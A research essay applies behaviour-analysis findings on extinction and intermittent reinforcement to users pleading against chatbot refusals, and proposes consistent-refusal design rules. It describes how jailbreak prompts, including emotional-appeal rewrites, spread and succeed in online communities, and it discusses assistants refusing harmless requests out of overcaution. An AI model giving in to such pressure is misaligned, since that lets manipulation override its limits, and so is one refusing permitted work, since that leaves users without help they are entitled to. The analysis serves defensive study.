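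After 20 puzzles, the assistant would give no one extra hints for the next ten. All participants would then face the same refusals, so any difference between the groups would have to come from what happened earlier.

The researchers would count appeals after each refusal, and raters who didn't know which group each participant was in would score how intense each appeal was. Participants who make no appeal have no message to rate, and leaving them out would bring back selection bias. One solution is to score their intensity as zero and also ask everyone how frustrated they feel.

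If the groups that sometimes got extra hints appealed more often than the consistent group, but no more intensely, people would have learned from occasional success only to persist. To show that they had learned to escalate, the people whose distress had brought hints would have to appeal more intensely than their partners. If all three groups became equally upset, the refusals would be the most likely cause. The researchers could tell half the participants before the last five puzzles that wording makes no difference, to see who stops at once. A session with a different assistant a week later would show whether the habit carries over.

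With about 175 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. That makes 525 people in total, fewer than Nahar and colleagues recruited.

Even a study using puzzles has ethical limits, because one group would learn that getting upset can make the assistant give in. The researchers should exclude people in crisis, keep the stakes low, and tell participants beforehand that the assistant may be unhelpful. Anyone should be able to leave with full pay. If a message suggested real danger, the script should stop and a person should respond. Afterwards, the researchers should explain exactly what determined when the assistant gave in.

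Running the same experiment on real pleas for harmful help would be much harder to justify. Kireyev notes that even an ordinary test of refusal policies requires a company to grant risky requests on purpose. The puzzle study would test whether people can learn to escalate with a chatbot, but if they didn't, the reason might be that they cared too little about getting a hint.

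## How successful appeals spread through prompt-sharing communities

In the puzzle experiment, people would learn only from their own hints, but elsewhere they can also learn by seeing what happens to others, which psychologists call observational learning. If the user in the earlier example posts the message that finally got the drafts, readers may try something similar the next time an assistant refuses them. A rare concession to one person could therefore teach many others to plead, even though no assistant has ever rewarded them for it.

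People who try to get around refusals copy one another. In the user study reported in *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), participants tried to jailbreak ChatGPT, and imitating existing strategies was one of their recurring approaches.

Many users might be interested in such prompts. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week in mid-2024. About 42% said a chatbot had refused them something, and 28% had tried to get an answer it had refused. So roughly two-thirds of those who had been refused had tried to get around a refusal at least once, although Kireyev found that most individual refusals end the conversation. In about equal numbers, they did it for entertainment, out of curiosity about the chatbot's limits, or because they wanted specific information.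 Grosse and Ebert did not ask about emotional pressure, but these motives suggest that many people who try to get around refusals are not upset.

### Fifty successes and 9,950 failures

Suppose 10,000 people each plead once with an assistant for something it has refused, and 0.5% of them succeed, leaving 50 successes and 9,950 failures. The people who succeed have something to show, while the others have little reason to post. If one in five of the successful people writes a post and one in 1,000 of the others does, readers will see about ten reports of success and ten of failure. Pleading will seem to work half the time, 100 times the true rate.

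Readers may also learn the wrong lesson from the successes. If the assistant gave in by chance, the wording of those 50 messages made no difference, but each user who posts one will credit the wording. That mistake can then spread to people who would never have made it themselves.

A community can also correct the mistake by pooling its members' results. Of 1,000 readers who try a prompt, about five will succeed if it was merely lucky, compared with about 100 if it works 10% of the time. One person would rarely send enough messages to notice this difference, but a large forum could collect enough results in a day. This only helps if readers report failures as well as successes.

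### From Reddit and Discord to websites

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced how jailbreak prompts spread in the first year after ChatGPT's release. (This is a different team from the one that studied chatbot addiction.) Of the 15,140 prompts the team collected from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets, 1,405 were jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one jailbreak, while 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days.

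The researchers sorted the jailbreaks by wording into 131 families. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, so two people are unlikely to have written very similar ones independently. Most families started on Reddit or Discord and reached websites last, after an average of 23 days. Some Discord users tried to prevent this spread by asking others not to post prompts publicly, where companies might notice them. One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

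Most prompt families did not spread far. About 91% had fewer than nine prompts, and these typically involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families involved an average of 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people passed on the prompts that worked. Comments often discussed whether a prompt was effective, which supports this, but a widely copied family will last longer whatever people's reasons for copying it.

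The prompts also grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. This resembles the escalation that happens when a company becomes stricter and users' earlier pleas stop working. But here a community escalated rather than one person, and a longer prompt doesn't necessarily express more distress.

An update could also end the rewards for everybody at once. The 55 prompts the researchers tested worked 69% of the time on average on an early version of GPT-3.5, but 39 of them worked less than 10% of the time on the version released in November 2023.

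Shen and colleagues counted posts, so they couldn't see how many people read a prompt and tried it but never posted anything. Those silent readers matter most for observational learning.

### Votes as a reward

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that its owner maintained from early 2023 until 2024. Users uploaded prompts, and other users voted them up if they worked and down if they failed. The site listed the prompts with the most net votes first.

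Skinner counted approval among the important human reinforcers, and an upvote is a form of approval. The community could therefore reward someone for sharing a plea even if the assistant never gave in to that person again. Readers can see from the votes which pleas worked for other people, so they can start with those and skip most of the failures.

Voting also affects which prompts stay in circulation, much as rewards affect which behaviours persist. Suppose users post a sad and a desperate version of the same plea, and the desperate one works slightly more often. It will tend to get more votes, more people will copy it, and someone may post an even more desperate version. The pleas on the site could become more intense over time even if no user becomes more upset.

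Net votes are a crude measure of success, however. A prompt with 60 upvotes and 20 downvotes scores 40, so it ranks above one with 30 upvotes and no downvotes, even though the first prompt failed for a quarter of its voters. Prompts near the top also get more visitors, and so more chances to collect votes. But users could change their votes, so a prompt's score could fall once it stopped working.

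Piet and colleagues used 188 archived copies of the site to simulate which prompts people might have used each day. They assumed that novices choose prompts in proportion to their net votes, and experienced users in proportion to how fast those votes are rising. If three prompts had 60, 30 and 10 net votes, 60% of novices would choose the first. If the third was gaining eight votes a day and the other two were gaining one each, 80% of experienced users would choose the third.

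In the simulation, different prompts dominated at different times in 2023. This shows how votes might guide which prompts people copy, but the researchers had no record of which ones visitors used. They also left out prompts that needed several messages, so the data contain no conversations in which a user becomes more upset after each refusal.

### Success rates in 2025

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected prompts from online communities between January and May 2025. After removing near-duplicates, it tested the remaining 198 on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

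| Source | Prompts | Share of all prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 42.9% | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 62 | 31.3% | 2.1% |
| Security forums | 15 | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| GitHub (a site for sharing code) | 36 | 18.2% | 1.3% |

Gasmi and colleagues say that 42.9% of the prompts were first seen on Discord. But they looked at the prompts at only one point in time, so a prompt they found on Discord may have started somewhere else.

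The success rates are uncertain too. The researchers rewrote each prompt in 71 ways before testing it, so the rates are largely for their own versions rather than what community members sent. In another analysis of about 22,000 tests, the rates were much higher, at 11.3% for prompts they had scored as low-risk and 16.9% for moderate-risk ones.

Rewriting a prompt as an emotional appeal succeeded 4.9% of the time, more often than any of the 70 other changes. If that advantage held for ordinary users, emotional prompts should get more votes wherever people vote for what works. But Peng and colleagues' simulated patients did no better with fear than with other kinds of pressure, so the advantage may depend on the request and the model.

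Even success rates of a few percent could keep a prompt in circulation. Suppose each post leads *n* readers to try the prompt once, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a share *q* of those who succeed write a post of their own. Each post then leads to an average of

*R* = *npq*

new posts. If *n* is 1,000 and *q* is one in 20, a success rate of 2.8% gives an *R* of 1.4, so each round of posts is larger than the last. At a success rate of 0.5%, *R* is 0.25 and the prompt soon disappears. The threshold in this example is 2%.

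The values of *n* and *q* are invented, and a real community would eventually run out of new readers. But the calculation shows that a modest change in how often an assistant gives in could have a large effect on how many people hear that it does. This effect would also help explain why most of the families in Shen and colleagues' study died out while a few spread widely.

### How many shared prompts use distress

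None of these studies reports what share of prompts use guilt, grief or threats of self-harm, so we can't tell whether that share has grown.

Gasmi and colleagues come closest to counting appeals to distress. They classed 52% of the Discord prompts as psychological, which is about 44 prompts, or 22% of the whole collection. But that category also includes appeals to authority and claims that everyone else is doing something. They mention prompts built around a personal crisis or a dead relative but don't say how many there were.

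Shen and colleagues named each of their 11 largest prompt families after its main approach, and none of those approaches was emotional appeal. The difference between the 2023 and 2025 findings is weak evidence that emotional prompts went from rare to common, because the two teams classified prompts differently, and a longer prompt in one of the 2023 families could easily include an emotional appeal.

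A classroom exercise gives a rough upper limit on how often one group of people used emotional appeals. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome try to jailbreak a small Italian model. Students used persuasion of some kind in 250 of the 1,364 conversations (18%). That count includes logical arguments, appeals to authority and simple repetition as well as emotional appeals, so emotional appeals appeared in at most 18% of conversations. Persuasion succeeded in 14.4% of the conversations where students used it, close to the 15.1% for role-play and fiction, which they used far more often. The students were completing an assignment, so their choices may not resemble those of people who want something badly.

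Prompt collections may also be the wrong place to look for distress. Piet and colleagues kept only prompts that would work with any request, and removed 1,036 long, story-like ones that would not. A plea about a former partner and three sleepless nights is too personal to be much use to anyone else. But the advice to sound desperate is easy to reuse and fits in one sentence of a comment, so researchers who collect only complete prompts would miss it.

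Measuring a trend would require a random sample of posts and comments from each year. Coders who didn't know the dates could mark which ones used or recommended guilt, grief or threats of self-harm. Ideally they would also rate the intensity of each appeal, because a growing number of mild pleas would be evidence of spread but not of escalation.

### When a platform closes a community

r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the best-known of these communities, had about 13,000 users when Shen and colleagues studied it in 2023. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), it had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025. The ban notice cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit.

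The Star (2025), relaying a WIRED investigation, apparently described the same ban. WIRED had alerted Reddit to a post in which a user asked others to alter a photo of a woman so that she appeared in a bikini. Reddit removed the post, and a spokesperson said the site prohibits intimate images made without consent. Neither report suggests that emotional appeals had anything to do with the ban.

Other platforms have also become stricter. X's terms of service have forbidden attempts to override AI safety controls since 15 January 2026. But PiunikaWeb reported that many of the displaced Reddit users were already moving to Discord.

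The move could slow the spread of prompts to casual readers, who are more likely to come across a public Reddit post than a Discord channel they have to join. It could also concentrate the most committed users where companies and researchers see less of what they share. The data from Gasmi and colleagues predate the ban, and no published study appears to have measured its effect.

### Scripted distress and felt distress

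The distress in a copied plea may be scripted rather than felt, with wording the sender chose because it gets results. Someone who copies a plea from a forum can sound desperate in the first message, before the assistant has refused anything. A company that looked only at the intensity of messages could mistake the arrival of a popular script for thousands of users becoming more upset.

The two kinds of distress can also occur in the same message. Someone in real trouble might borrow another person's words because they fit. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI model, describes users who explored severe distress through fiction. It was often unclear what the stories meant to them, but two users briefly disclosed real distress or said they were using role-play to deal with trauma.

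Sincere messages can sound like scripts, too. *Who's in Charge?* also describes people struggling with a breakup or rejection who kept using phrases such as "I'm falling apart". An assistant that treated familiar wording as a sign of manipulation would suspect these users.

People can also learn from seeing other people's genuine distress get results. *Me and My Bot* (2026) describes how users of a companion app flooded Reddit with posts about grief, betrayal and loss after the company removed something they valued. Within weeks, the company began restoring it. Other users could have concluded that public distress works. But the company also learned from the posts how its change had affected people, so it may have been responding to new information rather than giving in. It may also have had other reasons, such as losing customers.

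### Whether scripts make assistants suspicious

If scripted pleas became common, a company might train its assistant to resist them, and that training might make it treat people in real need with more suspicion. Gasmi and colleagues argue that models already have trouble distinguishing genuine emotion from manipulation.

Even a very accurate detector would make many mistakes if scripts were rare. The best detector that Piet and colleagues built caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary messages. Suppose an assistant receives a million distressed messages, and 1,000 of them are scripts. A detector this accurate would catch 997 scripts but also flag 999 sincere messages, so about half of the messages it flagged would be sincere.

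Scripted distress would probably be harder to detect than the jailbreaks in that study, which were reusable prompts that looked quite different from most ordinary messages. A good script looks like a sincere plea. With a 5% false positive rate on sincere messages, the detector would wrongly flag about 50,000 people to catch fewer than 1,000 scripts.

In many cases the assistant doesn't need to know whether the user's despair is real or copied. Either way, it should decline to write to the former partner, and it can ask about the sleepless nights. Responding kindly to a script does little harm, but treating a sincere message as a trick could discourage someone from asking for help again.

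Miao and colleagues found that two small models were overcautious with emotional requests, but did not examine whether shared prompts had caused this. A company could test this by training two copies of a model, only one of them with examples of scripted pleas to refuse, and sending both the same harmless requests from upset users. If the copy trained on those examples refused more of the requests, training against scripted pleas would be making the model less helpful to people in real distress.

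## What consistent responses achieve, and what an assistant could copy

If an assistant always gave the same answer to the same facts, neither a copied script nor a sincere outburst would change the outcome. But no assistant would manage this every time, so a company needs to know how much harm occasional lapses do.

Behaviour analysts measure such lapses with procedural fidelity, the share of occasions on which people respond to a behaviour as planned. The boy's aunt, for example, lowered the fidelity of his family's plan when she went back into his bedroom.

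### How many lapses a treatment can survive

*Parametric evaluation of procedural fidelity level with combined errors* (O'Neill, Rey and colleagues, 2026) tested five levels of fidelity on adults who clicked a button for points. The three highest scorers won $50, $30 and $20. For the first 90 seconds of each round, a click could earn a point every four seconds. The rule then changed without warning. For the next three and a half minutes, participants earned a point for every two seconds they went without clicking, and a click earned nothing and restarted the two seconds.

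At 100% fidelity, the computer followed the new rule exactly. At lower levels, it sometimes rewarded clicks and sometimes failed to reward pauses. At 80%, each click had a 20% chance of earning a point and each two-second pause had an 80% chance. At 20%, those chances were reversed. Most participants went through every level twice, starting each session with 100%.

The researchers counted the treatment as effective if clicking fell by at least 80% on average over the three and a half minutes. The last two columns of the table show the calculated earnings under the rules for someone who only waited or who clicked once a second.

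| Fidelity | Rounds in which treatment worked | Median fall in clicking | Points per minute for waiting | Points per minute for clicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 of 22 | 93.5% | 30 | 0 |
| 80% | 17 of 22 | 91.5% | 24 | 12 |
| 60% | 13 of 21 | 94% | 18 | 24 |
| 40% | 7 of 20 | 54.5% | 12 | 36 |
| 20% | 2 of 22 | 5.5% | 6 | 48 |

The treatment failed for most people at 40% and 20%. The results come from only 11 people, after the researchers excluded two whose clicking had not fallen during the first round of perfect treatment. Only the 20% level differed significantly from 100%, so the study doesn't show exactly where treatment starts to fail. Perfect treatment did no better than 80%, perhaps because it always came first, when people were still working out the rule.

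At 60% fidelity, a fast clicker would have earned more by clicking, but most people stopped. They had already learned to wait, and someone who has stopped clicking is unlikely to discover that clicks are being rewarded again. One participant clicked only once during a round at 40% fidelity and happened to earn nothing. In a similar experiment by Hronek and Kestner, people who started with perfect treatment were also less affected by later mistakes. The first few refusals a user receives may therefore matter most, because a user who learns early that pleading doesn't work will plead less and so discover fewer of the assistant's later lapses.

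Hronek and Kestner also found that rewarding the unwanted behaviour did more damage than failing to reward the alternative. In an older experiment, St. Peter Pipkin and colleagues gave students two buttons. Students did not return to clicking the wrong button, no matter how often the right one went unrewarded, as long as the wrong one was never rewarded. For an assistant, giving in to an outburst may be a worse mistake than overlooking a calm message.

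These results don't show that a company can settle for 60%. The participants could earn points by waiting, but a user gets nothing for not pleading, so if the assistant gives in to even one plea in 20, a user still gets more by pleading than by staying silent. O'Neill and colleagues caution that such short rounds may capture people's first reactions to a new rule rather than the habits they would form.

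### A calm request that works

In functional communication training, therapists first find out what a child gets from outbursts, such as a toy, attention or a break from a task. They then teach the child to get the same thing with a calm request, and usually stop rewarding the outbursts.

*Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* (Fisher, Greer and colleagues, 2018) describes the teaching procedure. A therapist withheld a favourite toy, prompted the child to touch or hand over a picture card, and then gave the toy back for 20 seconds. The therapist prompted immediately at first, then waited two, five and finally ten seconds, which gave the child time to ask without help. If the child had an outburst within three seconds of asking, the therapist waited for another request without an outburst, to avoid accidentally rewarding the outburst.

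*Cortisol as a Biomarker for Stress* (Smith, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when people with limited communication are reacting to specific events, such as losing a toy, treatments based on this method reduce destructive behaviour by more than 80% in over 90% of cases.

A child who still gets a toy by screaming has little reason to ask calmly, so calm requests may not replace the outbursts. *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction* (MacNaul, Cividini-Motta and Randall, 2024) summarizes a series of 21 cases by Hagopian and colleagues. In 11 of them, therapists first tried the training without extinction, so a calm request and an outburst earned the same reward. None of the 11 reached the goal of a 90% reduction in problem behaviour, which instead increased by 17.4% on average.

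MacNaul and colleagues had more success with four autistic children aged 2 to 10. They kept rewarding both problem behaviour and calm requests, but gave a better, longer or faster reward for the calm requests. Dominick, aged two, used to pull people's clothing to get toys. In one condition, he got a toy immediately if he handed over a card, but after 40 seconds if he pulled clothes. In another, he waited 40 seconds either way, but the card got him 35 seconds of play instead of 10. Problem behaviour fell in all four children under both kinds of condition the researchers tried.

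Other trials without extinction have had mixed results. In a study by Briggs and colleagues, changing only the quality of the reward reduced problem behaviour in two of four participants. MacNaul and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behaviour they treated, including Dominick's, was mild.

Copying this approach directly would mean giving upset users slower or worse help, which would be cruel to someone in real trouble. An assistant can instead improve how it responds to calm messages. It can't teach the user in the earlier example a calm way to get the drafts, because it should refuse every version of that request while the former partner wants no contact. But the user may want the drafts because the silence is hard to bear. If the user writes calmly, the assistant could help with that, such as by drafting a letter the user won't send or planning how to get through the evening.

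These alternatives may not replace what the user wanted. *Kind Extinction* describes a trial by Ingvarsson and colleagues with three children who misbehaved to escape tasks. Giving the children favourite items whatever they did reduced misbehaviour in two of them, even though misbehaving could still get them out of the task. Adding extinction, so that misbehaving no longer got them out of it, worked better. Unconditional help might similarly reduce pleading, but it would probably do more if pleading also stopped getting users what they wanted.

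### When the calm request stops working

A parent can't hand over a tablet every time a child asks, so therapists gradually reduce how often a calm request works. They usually use signals, such as a coloured card, to show the child when asking will work. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* examined 25 cases in which therapists used such signals. Destructive behaviour returned at least once in 19 of the cases, and after 47 of the 111 steps that made rewards scarcer.

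Where the behaviour returned, it rose from an average of 13% of its original level in the worst session before such a step to 66% in the worst session after it.

Some of these returns may have been ordinary bad days, though. The researchers counted a return if any of the first three sessions after a step was worse than all of the last five before it. If the steps made no difference and no sessions tied, the worst of those eight sessions would be among the last three 38% of the time, close to the 42% they observed. Ties between sessions without outbursts would lower that 38%, so chance probably doesn't explain all the returns.

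Outside a clinic, a child's calm request can fail because a parent is on the telephone. A long period of successful treatment may not protect against destructive behaviour returning when this happens. In one of the experiments that Mitteer and colleagues compared, six children received three times as many treatment sessions in one room as in another. When their calm requests later stopped working, destructive behaviour came back less strongly in the room with more sessions for four children and more strongly there for the other two. A follow-up by Greer and colleagues tried a wider range of treatment lengths and again found no consistent benefit from longer treatment.

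A chatbot's alternatives to a refused request therefore have to keep working. A user who had stopped pleading because the assistant reliably helped with unsent letters might start pleading again if an update made it refuse those too.

### Comfort while the answer stays no

Extinction often includes ignoring the person, but it doesn't have to. The therapists in *Kind Extinction* comforted four autistic children aged 3 and 4 during tantrums while withholding the toy or break they wanted. A therapist might offer a hand to hold and say that cleaning up can feel really hard, then continue with the task. If a gesture made a child more upset, the therapist tried a different one.

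Tantrums fell by 62% to 88% during treatment, and two to four weeks later they were at least 94% below their original rate. Calm requests earned the toy or break both before and during treatment, so the improvement didn't come from a new way of asking. It came after tantrums stopped working and therapists began offering comfort. The study didn't compare this treatment with ordinary extinction, so it can't show that the comfort helped, only that it didn't prevent the improvement.

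This is encouraging for assistants that refuse warmly, at least when the user wants something other than company.

### Rules an assistant could follow

The first rule is to change the answer only in response to facts, however intensely the user states them. If the user's third furious message mentions that the former partner has asked about collecting their daughter, the assistant should help with a reply, as it would if the message were calm. A separate program could help by rewriting the conversation in neutral language before the model decides whether to help, but it would have to keep any statement of danger.

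Second, any help the assistant would offer after the fourth message should be available after the first. A company could identify that help by running simulated conversations and collecting everything its assistant agrees to after several pleas. Its staff could then decide which of these concessions are acceptable. The assistant should offer the acceptable ones, such as the unsent letter, immediately and refuse the rest however often the user pleads.

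An assistant shouldn't wait for users to sound distressed before it shows warmth or asks about their safety. When someone asks for help contacting a person who has cut them off, the assistant can say that this sounds painful and ask how they are coping, even if the request is one flat sentence. A user who wants concern then has less reason to sound desperate. The subject of the request should prompt the question, not just its tone, because someone who wants a recipe doesn't usually need to be asked whether they are safe. Someone who reveals serious danger still needs a stronger response.

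The assistant should also be clear about what it won't do, what it can still do and what would change its answer. In the example, it could explain that it won't write to the former partner while they want no contact, that asking again won't change this, and that it can help with an unsent letter. It could add that a practical matter, such as arrangements for the daughter, would change its answer. The signals in the thinning study had a similar purpose, but the behaviour still came back in most of those cases, so a clear explanation won't always prevent pleading.

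Finally, companies should make refusal decisions less random. The wording can still vary, because a model can first decide whether to help and then write its reply. Setting the temperature to zero for the decision would help, although Larsen found that some answers still changed. The model could also make the decision several times and follow the majority. If it would grant a request 20% of the time, a majority of five independent decisions would grant it about 6% of the time, and a majority of nine about 2%.

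Voting doesn't help with requests that the model grants half the time, because the majority vote is as unpredictable as a single response. For these requests, the company could write a clearer rule, or save the first decision and apply it whenever the same user sends the same request. Saving the decision would stop users from turning a refusal into a yes by pressing regenerate, but two users with the same request could still get different answers.

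### Where the concessions fall

A simple calculation shows how much these rules could change what users are rewarded for. Suppose 10,000 users each send up to four messages asking for something the assistant should refuse. Each message is more upset than the last but adds no relevant facts, and users stop once the assistant gives in. If its chance of giving in rises from 2% to 5%, 10% and 20%, the chance of at least one concession is

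1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.33.

To succeed on the third message, a user must fail twice first, so the chance is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.10, or about 9%. The chance of succeeding on the fourth is about 17%. These two messages, in which the user is most upset, account for 79% of first concessions.

The table compares this pattern with three others. In the last one, the assistant makes a single decision about the first message and keeps to it.

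| Chance of giving in | Users who get a concession | After messages 1 and 2 | After messages 3 and 4 | Share after messages 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% | 3,297 (33%) | 690 | 2,607 | 79% |
| 5% each time | 1,855 (19%) | 975 | 880 | 47% |
| About 9.5% each time | 3,297 (33%) | 1,813 | 1,484 | 45% |
| 5% once, then fixed | 500 (5%) | 500 | 0 | 0% |

Giving in at a flat 5% rate cuts the number of users rewarded after their third or fourth message by about two-thirds, partly because it means giving in less often overall. The third pattern removes this difference by giving in to as many users as the first, but without favouring distress, and it still rewards 43% fewer users after the two most upset messages.

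Even if an assistant is equally likely to give in after each message, nearly half of first concessions follow the third or fourth message, so users can still mistakenly learn that distress worked. Deciding only once avoids this, because any mistaken concession then follows the first message, which is the calmest.

The percentages are invented. Real users would get fewer late concessions under the first three patterns, because most people leave after one refusal. A company could replace the invented figures with its own by sending its assistant the same four messages many times.

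### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to firm rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. But they think rules make sense in some cases, including where a lack of firm commitments "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation".

A refusal that sometimes gives way to pleading creates that kind of incentive, even when the user isn't trying to manipulate anyone. Under the first rule above, the assistant would still judge what the facts are and whether they matter, but intensity alone wouldn't count.

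Askell and Carlsmith also warn that a model taught to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to prioritize protecting itself over helping. The same could happen if a company required safety questions mechanically. In a separate post about users' wellbeing, Anthropic says it wants Claude to respond with empathy and describes its work on reducing sycophancy, both of which fit an assistant that can be kind without giving in.

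OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives its models a chain of command for resolving conflicts between goals such as being useful and preventing serious harm. It also states that the company's production models do not yet fully follow it. This lack of fidelity is a problem because users learn from what the assistant does, even when that differs from the written policy.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that AI systems need a clear public framework for how they should behave. Publishing the rules could discourage pleading if users learned from them that a more desperate message wouldn't change a refusal. OpenAI's principles for teenage users also include setting clear expectations, which is close to the rule about explaining what the assistant can still do.

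OpenAI already estimates how often its models' replies in sensitive conversations fall short of its standards. To check whether an assistant follows the rules proposed here, a company would also need to measure how often it maintains a correct refusal when the user adds only pressure, and how often it changes its answer when the user calmly adds a fact that should change it. Both measures are needed because an assistant that never changed its answer would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

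### When consistency makes things worse

Making an assistant consistent can make its mistaken refusals permanent. Suppose an assistant grants a reasonable request only half the time, at random. A user who tries three times has an 88% chance of getting help. If the company saves the first decision and reuses it, half of these users will never get help, however often they ask. A company should therefore check how many harmless requests its assistant refuses before it removes the randomness. It should also give users a calm way to appeal, ideally to a process that looks at the request afresh, and ask them what the assistant misunderstood rather than how badly they want the answer.

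Always saying yes would also be consistent and make pleading unnecessary. For harmless requests, this is the better solution. A company shouldn't keep refusing to explain a medical term just because it has refused before. Consistency is a reason not to let pleading change a justified refusal, but it can't show that the refusal was justified. That justification has to come from the harm that helping would do, which in the example falls on the former partner.

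The evidence may also not transfer well to chatbots. Most of the treatment studies involved children with developmental disabilities, whose therapists had first worked out the reasons for each child's behavior. A chatbot company usually knows far less about a user. Therapists can control most of what happens in a treatment room, while a user can open a more lenient chatbot in another window. The clicking experiment involved healthy adults, but they were playing for points and had little reason to become upset.

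These differences affect some rules more than others. A company can't learn from the studies how closely its assistant must follow the rules or how quickly users would stop pleading. But offering acceptable help immediately and explaining a refusal clearly are worth doing even if users never learn to escalate, because they save people time and frustration.

### What extinction may do to people

Some autistic people who have experienced extinction object to it, as do other critics. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* (Leaf, Cihon and colleagues, 2021) discusses Ram, a critic who argues that extinction, including planned ignoring, conflicts with research on child development and can cause trauma.

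Leaf and colleagues, whose team included behaviour analysts, parents and autistic people, reply that existing research doesn't appear to show that extinction causes trauma, and they point to studies with good outcomes. But they concede that most studies of extinction didn't measure trauma directly, and they call for research that does. That gap weakens their reply considerably, because researchers who count only tantrums could miss serious harm.

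Few researchers have measured what children feel during these treatments. Smith and colleagues tested the saliva of two autistic boys for cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress. One boy's level tended to rise after situations that provoked his destructive behaviour, while the other's was high in every condition. The researchers note that it is still unclear whether successful treatment reduces stress or only the behaviour. *Kind Extinction* does not settle this either, because its therapists did not measure whether their comfort made the children less distressed.

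Leaf and colleagues suggest that behaviour analysts work with autistic people and others to decide when extinction is acceptable, and whether some forms never are. Chatbot users should have a similar say, particularly those who have turned to one in a crisis. Parents agree to a child's treatment and can ask a therapist to stop, but people who open a chatbot haven't agreed to let a company treat their behaviour.

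The rules above don't require such treatment. Under them, an assistant withholds only what would do harm, and users can be upset and still receive attention. Making it the goal to reduce visible distress would be dangerous, because an assistant could achieve that by ignoring people until they stopped mentioning how they felt. A company should therefore judge the rules by whether distress still changes its assistant's refusals and whether users get the help they need, not by how few upset messages it receives.
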